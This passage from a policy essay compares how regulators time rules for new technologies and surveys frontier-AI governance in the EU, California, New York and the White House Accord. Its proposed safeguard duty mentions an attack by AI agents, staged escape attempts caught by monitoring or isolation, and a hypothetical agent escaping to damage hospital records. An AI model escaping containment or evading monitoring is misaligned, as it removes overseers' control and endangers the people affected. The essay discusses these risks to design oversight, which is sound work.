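The calculation treats the three technologies as a random sample, but in practice people pick cases they have heard of. Vermeer says he chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them. That makes sense for testing popular arguments, but it is a poor way to find out how often early fears prove right.

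Recombinant DNA, modified crops and nanomaterials are a biased sample of new technologies. Each became famous partly because people argued about its dangers before there was much evidence of harm. Leaded petrol and asbestos did enormous damage but rarely come up in discussions of premature regulation, because governments did not regulate them prematurely. Someone who studied only those two would conclude that governments should always act sooner.

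A mistaken rule can continue to affect software after the rule is gone. American export controls on encryption led engineers to build deliberately weak options into technical standards. Vermeer reports that researchers were still finding security flaws linked to this practice in 2023, more than two decades after the government had largely dismantled the controls.

The lie detector supports the opposite lesson, because it became entrenched wherever nobody had to approve it, even though it was unreliable. Aidinoff and Kaiser explain that an American judge rejected it as evidence in the 1920s, and scientists have repeatedly helped keep it out of court since. Little restricted its use elsewhere, and by 1983 a congressional research office estimated that employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year, despite limited evidence that the tests worked.

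Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend comparing several cases for this reason, and complain that commentators on AI usually cite either the wartime atomic bomb project or Asilomar. Comparing more cases makes it harder to mistake one outcome for a general rule, but it does not remove the bias, since historians also choose what to write about.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute copied Asilomar directly, holding an invitation-only conference at the same site that produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Thousands of people and organisations have since signed them. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that this repeated the original meeting's main fault, which was to let the people who build a technology decide which of its dangers deserve discussion, so that everyone else can only react.

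Critics charge that the 2017 process promoted the organisers' own concern with the distant future, gave the public little part in the discussion and strengthened the industry's control over AI policy. The first two charges seem fair, since the principles assumed that AI would bring great benefits if managed well, and the experts met by invitation. The third fits less easily with the institute's 2023 letter, which asked AI companies to stop their most advanced work.

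Many of the original Asilomar organisers later shared some of these doubts. In 2000 Alexander Capron, a lawyer who had addressed the 1975 meeting, organised a follow-up that included philosophers, historians and officials. According to Blue and Hogan, the participants agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and powerful commercial interests made it hard to trust scientists to regulate themselves. The dispute over genetically modified food had also shown that assurances about containment did not satisfy people with other objections. AI already has all of these problems, so an Asilomar for AI would begin in conditions closer to those of 2000 than those of 1975.

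Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers made AI one of five main themes, but they dealt with its use in biotechnology, where it could help people design new organisms, and did not try to write general rules for AI. They also put biological weapons on the agenda, which the 1975 organisers had refused to do.

Aidinoff and Kaiser think admirers of Asilomar misunderstand why it worked. In their account, the scientists' meeting was a small part of a longer process that included public hearings in Cambridge and similar discussions in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and other cities. None of these places accepted the scientists' recommendations without debate, and the biotechnology industry flourished in Cambridge despite the city's stricter rules. Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend that AI likewise have oversight from outside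 the research community, with regular reviews that include both specialists and other people with a stake in the result.

But wider participation takes time. Cambridge took more than seven months to go from its first hearing to an ordinance, and at the current rate measured by METR, AI time horizons would double twice in that period. A government could save some of that time by consulting the public on which risks to tolerate, then letting officials revise the technical details between consultations.

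## How current frontier AI rules handle timing

In December 2026, companies that build frontier models are covered by a European law, two American state laws and a set of promises to the White House. Nobody planned these as one system. The four tests introduced at the beginning apply to each: whether anyone can tighten it, whether anyone can loosen it, whether it produces evidence, and what happens if officials do nothing.

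### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built with them. According to the online guide *EU AI Act*, every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on it, obey copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

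These duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies had another year to comply, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code has little legal force, and since July 2026 the Commission has been able to approve such codes without a formal legal act, so this one should be fairly easy to replace.

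The threshold for presuming systemic risk is still 10²⁵ training operations, but the Commission must change this figure when technological progress makes it necessary (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*). It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the national governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission may also update the criteria it uses to designate individual models, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk (European Commission's *Article 52*).

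The Commission can therefore tighten or loosen the rule within about six months of adopting a change, but it has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief governments on a new threshold (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal note listed the threshold among the Commission's priorities but put off work on the systemic-risk criteria (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

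The delay may have done some good. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10²⁶, it would have dropped the presumption for most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable. But nobody outside Anthropic knew that until December, so any benefit would have been luck.

The Act does better at producing evidence, because it requires developers to report incidents. Its reviews are less useful. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out a yearly review, but only of the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The duties on general-purpose models will not be reviewed until the evaluation of the whole law, due by August 2029. At the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would double almost nine times before then.

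The Act does not require approval before release, so a developer can release its model if the Commission does nothing. But under the EU's rule for GMOs, no one can plant a new crop until officials approve it.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps police recognise faces. The main rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products that other safety laws already cover from August 2027 to August 2028. It left the duties on general-purpose models in force.

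The amendment's preamble gives two main reasons. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and the national authorities that were to enforce the rules were set up late. Together, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

This can reasonably be called learning. The law requires a high-risk system to be accurate, for example, but a company needs a standard to know how accurate and how to measure it. The EU had already had this problem with nanomaterials, which it defined before laboratories could agree on how to count the particles. Legislators found that they had misjudged the preparation time and corrected the mistake quickly. The amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025 became law about eight months later, whereas the reform for gene-edited plants took three years, perhaps because no deadline forced a decision.

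The EU postponed its rules because officials and standards bodies had not finished their work, and the preamble does not say that the systems turned out to be less dangerous. The NIH, by contrast, relaxed its guidelines after researchers had tested *E. coli* K-12.

The postponement also delays the evidence needed to review the rules. For its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission asked governments whether the list of high-risk uses needed changing. Most of those that answered thought it was too early to say because the rules did not yet apply. They will still have that reason in each yearly review until December 2027.

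Delay has a less obvious drawback because older systems are exempt. A system already on sale when the rules begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of it. Each month of delay therefore adds systems that may never have to comply, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This is a small example of the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

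The Commission had proposed that the rules start six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but give nobody a reason to finish early. If the standards are late again, the rules will still apply unless legislators change the dates.

So the EU learned something about how hard the rules were to apply, but it neglected the question of danger. The same amendment contains a better example of learning. For its review, the Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025 and found that the law did not ban systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Legislators, who were already negotiating the amendment, added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026.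 The review may not have caused the ban, but the EU identified a harm from actual cases and closed the gap within months.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and how it will reduce them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which a law on products would not cover.

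SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to each company. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The safeguards can therefore be adjusted very easily, though only by the company.

The state government cannot change the law's definitions quickly, because the technology department's yearly recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes a bill. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, within a month of Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute, so they will test the system well.

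New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amended version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar disclosures but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish yearly reports. An office that works on AI all year should notice an outdated rule sooner than the legislature would, but the legislature will still have to pass a bill to change the statute.

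Congress could override both laws. The White House has proposed a national framework that would replace state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but it had not become law by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal them.

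OpenAI also wants a federal law, but one that Congress bases on rules the states have developed first, which its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls "reverse federalism". This is an attractive way to learn from experience, but there is little experience so far, because California's law is less than a year old and New York's has not taken effect. If Congress replaced them now, it would know little about how they perform, and the states might be unable to step in if the federal version proved too weak. One advantage of a federal law is that Congress could correct a single statute for the whole country instead of waiting for each state to correct its own.

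### The White House Accord and other federal measures

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed what the White House called a "morally binding" accord. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee everyone involved.

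The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

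This is faster than the EPA, which took two and a half years just to set up its voluntary programme for nanomaterials, which most companies then ignored. The accord should do better on participation, because six well-known companies have signed it publicly and would be embarrassed to miss a deadline. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so hiring them does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will learn what they find.

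The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They can tighten or loosen these standards as fast as they can agree. If they fail to agree, or one of them misses a deadline, the companies can still train and sell their models. The accord says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". For now, the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to the vice president's remarks reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

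The government has a separate process for reviewing new frontier models, which outsiders cannot easily judge. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework, and officials reportedly finished it in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In September a coalition letter from ARI (2026), an AI policy group, asked the president to release it. Some secrecy is sensible if the framework describes how to find dangerous capabilities, but withholding all of it prevents outsiders from pointing out any mistakes.

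Existing law has been the fastest tool for regulating frontier AI. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress calls this unprecedented. The action shows that the American government can act quickly without a new AI law. But it gave other developers little guidance, because they had no published standard for what would lead to the same treatment.

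### Safeguards tied to capability levels

Many companies also have their own safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. A company might decide, for instance, to strengthen security and restrict access if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It looks for early signs of the ability during development and tests more thoroughly if it finds them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has both stages and sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy and loss of control.

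Companies began publishing frontier AI safety policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had done so by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The approach resembles the NIH's four containment levels. A harmless model needs few precautions and a more dangerous one needs more, so nobody has to predict when the dangerous one will arrive. That makes these frameworks better suited to a fast-changing technology than a fixed list of requirements. But the NIH decided which experiments belonged at which level, whereas an AI company sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and can change either when a rival gets ahead. California's law requires companies to publish such changes but does not let the state reject them.

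### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who may amend it | On what evidence | How fast | Is information compulsory? | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Commission for the threshold and criteria; Parliament and governments for the duties | Technological progress | Three to six months after the Commission adopts a change; longer for the duties | Yes | Threshold stays; companies may release models |
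| EU high-risk rules | Commission for the list of uses; Parliament and governments for the rest | Comparison with the risks of uses already listed | The same for the list; about eight months for the Omnibus | Yes, once the rules apply | Rules start in December 2027 and August 2028; unchanged older systems are mostly exempt |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | Yearly advice from the technology department | As long as a bill takes | Yes | Definitions stay; companies choose their safeguards |
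| New York's RAISE Act | State legislature | Yearly reports from the oversight office | As long as a bill takes | Yes, from January 2027 | Much as in California |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed it | Whatever they find persuasive | As soon as they agree | No | Companies carry on |
| Company frameworks | Each company | Its own tests | At once | Only where a law requires it | The company decides |

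The rules that can change fastest are voluntary. The binding rules mostly require companies to assess and report risks, and leave them a lot of freedom over safeguards. The Commission comes closest to combining speed with legal force, but it can use its quick powers mainly to change which models the law covers, not what developers have to do. None of the bodies listed has a standing power to respond to incident reports by requiring a specific new safeguard from every developer within three months.

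### A provisional safeguard duty

A legislature could create that power without giving an agency unlimited discretion. Suppose it wants to prevent another attack like the one by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but does not know how often such attacks are likely to happen or which precautions work best.

The law might require developers to register any model above a fairly low compute threshold and test it for a short list of dangerous abilities. If a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, the developer would have to run it in an isolated system that an outside auditor has tried to break out of, and monitor it continuously. This would apply to models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

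Every registered developer must report its test results, the cost of its safeguards and how much effort it put into the tests. It must also report any escape within 72 hours. Developers just below the threshold file a much shorter report, so that officials can tell whether the threshold excludes important models.

A national safety agency reviews the duty every six months. Time horizons would roughly triple in that period at METR's current rate. The agency can change the tests, the list of abilities and the required safeguards. It must publish each proposal with its evidence, accept comments for 30 days and answer them in writing. The NIH similarly had to publish its proposals after 1978. If the agency also takes 30 days to draft a change and 30 to decide on it, the process lasts about three months. Only the legislature can ban a type of model or end the reporting.

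In an emergency, the agency can tighten the rules immediately for up to 60 days. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a far stricter treaty to prevent the creation of superintelligence, under which the head of the treaty's technical body could similarly change key thresholds for up to 30 days. A longer period makes sense for the agency because public comments alone take 30 days.

The default when the agency fails to act depends on whether a mistake can be undone. If the agency misses a review, the duty stays in force. A developer can apply to exempt a particular model if an auditor supports the application, and the agency has 60 days to answer. If the agency doesn't answer, the exemption takes effect for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, because the agency can later order the company to withdraw the model. If the company wants to publish the weights, the application fails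 without an answer, because nobody can recall published weights.

Suppose the law takes effect in January, and by July developers have reported 40 staged escape attempts. Monitoring caught 39, while isolation stopped only 25 and greatly slowed ordinary research. The agency proposes to keep the monitoring requirement and drop the isolation requirement, and the change takes effect in October. If an AI agent had instead escaped in March and damaged a hospital's records, the agency could have ordered every developer to disconnect similar agents from the internet that week. The order would have lapsed in May unless the agency had confirmed it through the usual procedure.

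This combination fits the earlier worked example on waiting, where rules did better if they produced evidence and were easy to lift. The compulsory reports are meant to supply the evidence, and the short procedure is meant to make the duty easy to lift.

### Objections from the four positions

Supporters of strict provisional rules would object that the duty comes too late, because it depends on tests of a model that already exists. The NIH prohibited putting a botulinum gene into a bacterium without waiting to see whether the result was dangerous. This is probably the most serious objection, and a six-monthly review does not solve the problem. The legislature could add a short list of prohibited training projects, but it would have to describe them in advance, which is much harder for AI than it was for known toxins.

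Supporters of a dedicated law before products reach the market would object to letting a model get an exemption because the agency missed its 60-day deadline. The agency is most likely to miss the deadline when it has too few staff or too many applications, so a dangerous model is most likely to get an exemption then. They would want a missed deadline to mean refusal for every model, with the company bearing the burden of proof. But the EU used that default for modified maize, and applications for two varieties went more than twenty years without an answer. The choice between the two defaults depends on how much a government trusts itself to fund the agency properly.

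People who would rather apply existing law to each product would object that the duty regulates an ability instead of its use. A hospital's security team needs a model that can break into networks so it can find weaknesses in its own, but an attacker could use the same model. The agency would impose the same safeguards on both uses, although their risks are very different. The exemptions help a little, but the objection is still a good one for models sold for a narrow purpose. It is weaker for internal research, as in the July 2026 attack, where there was no product for another regulator to examine.

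Finally, those who want to collect information first would ask whether anyone is ready to carry out the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that OpenAI's proposed federal framework looks like a list of obligations but is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites", and that its evaluations and audits depend on earlier steps. The EU's late standards show how easily such steps can be delayed. A legislature could meet much of the objection by requiring reports immediately and safeguards once the agency has approved a test, or on a fixed date if it has not approved one by then. The Commission's original timetable for high-risk AI worked similarly.
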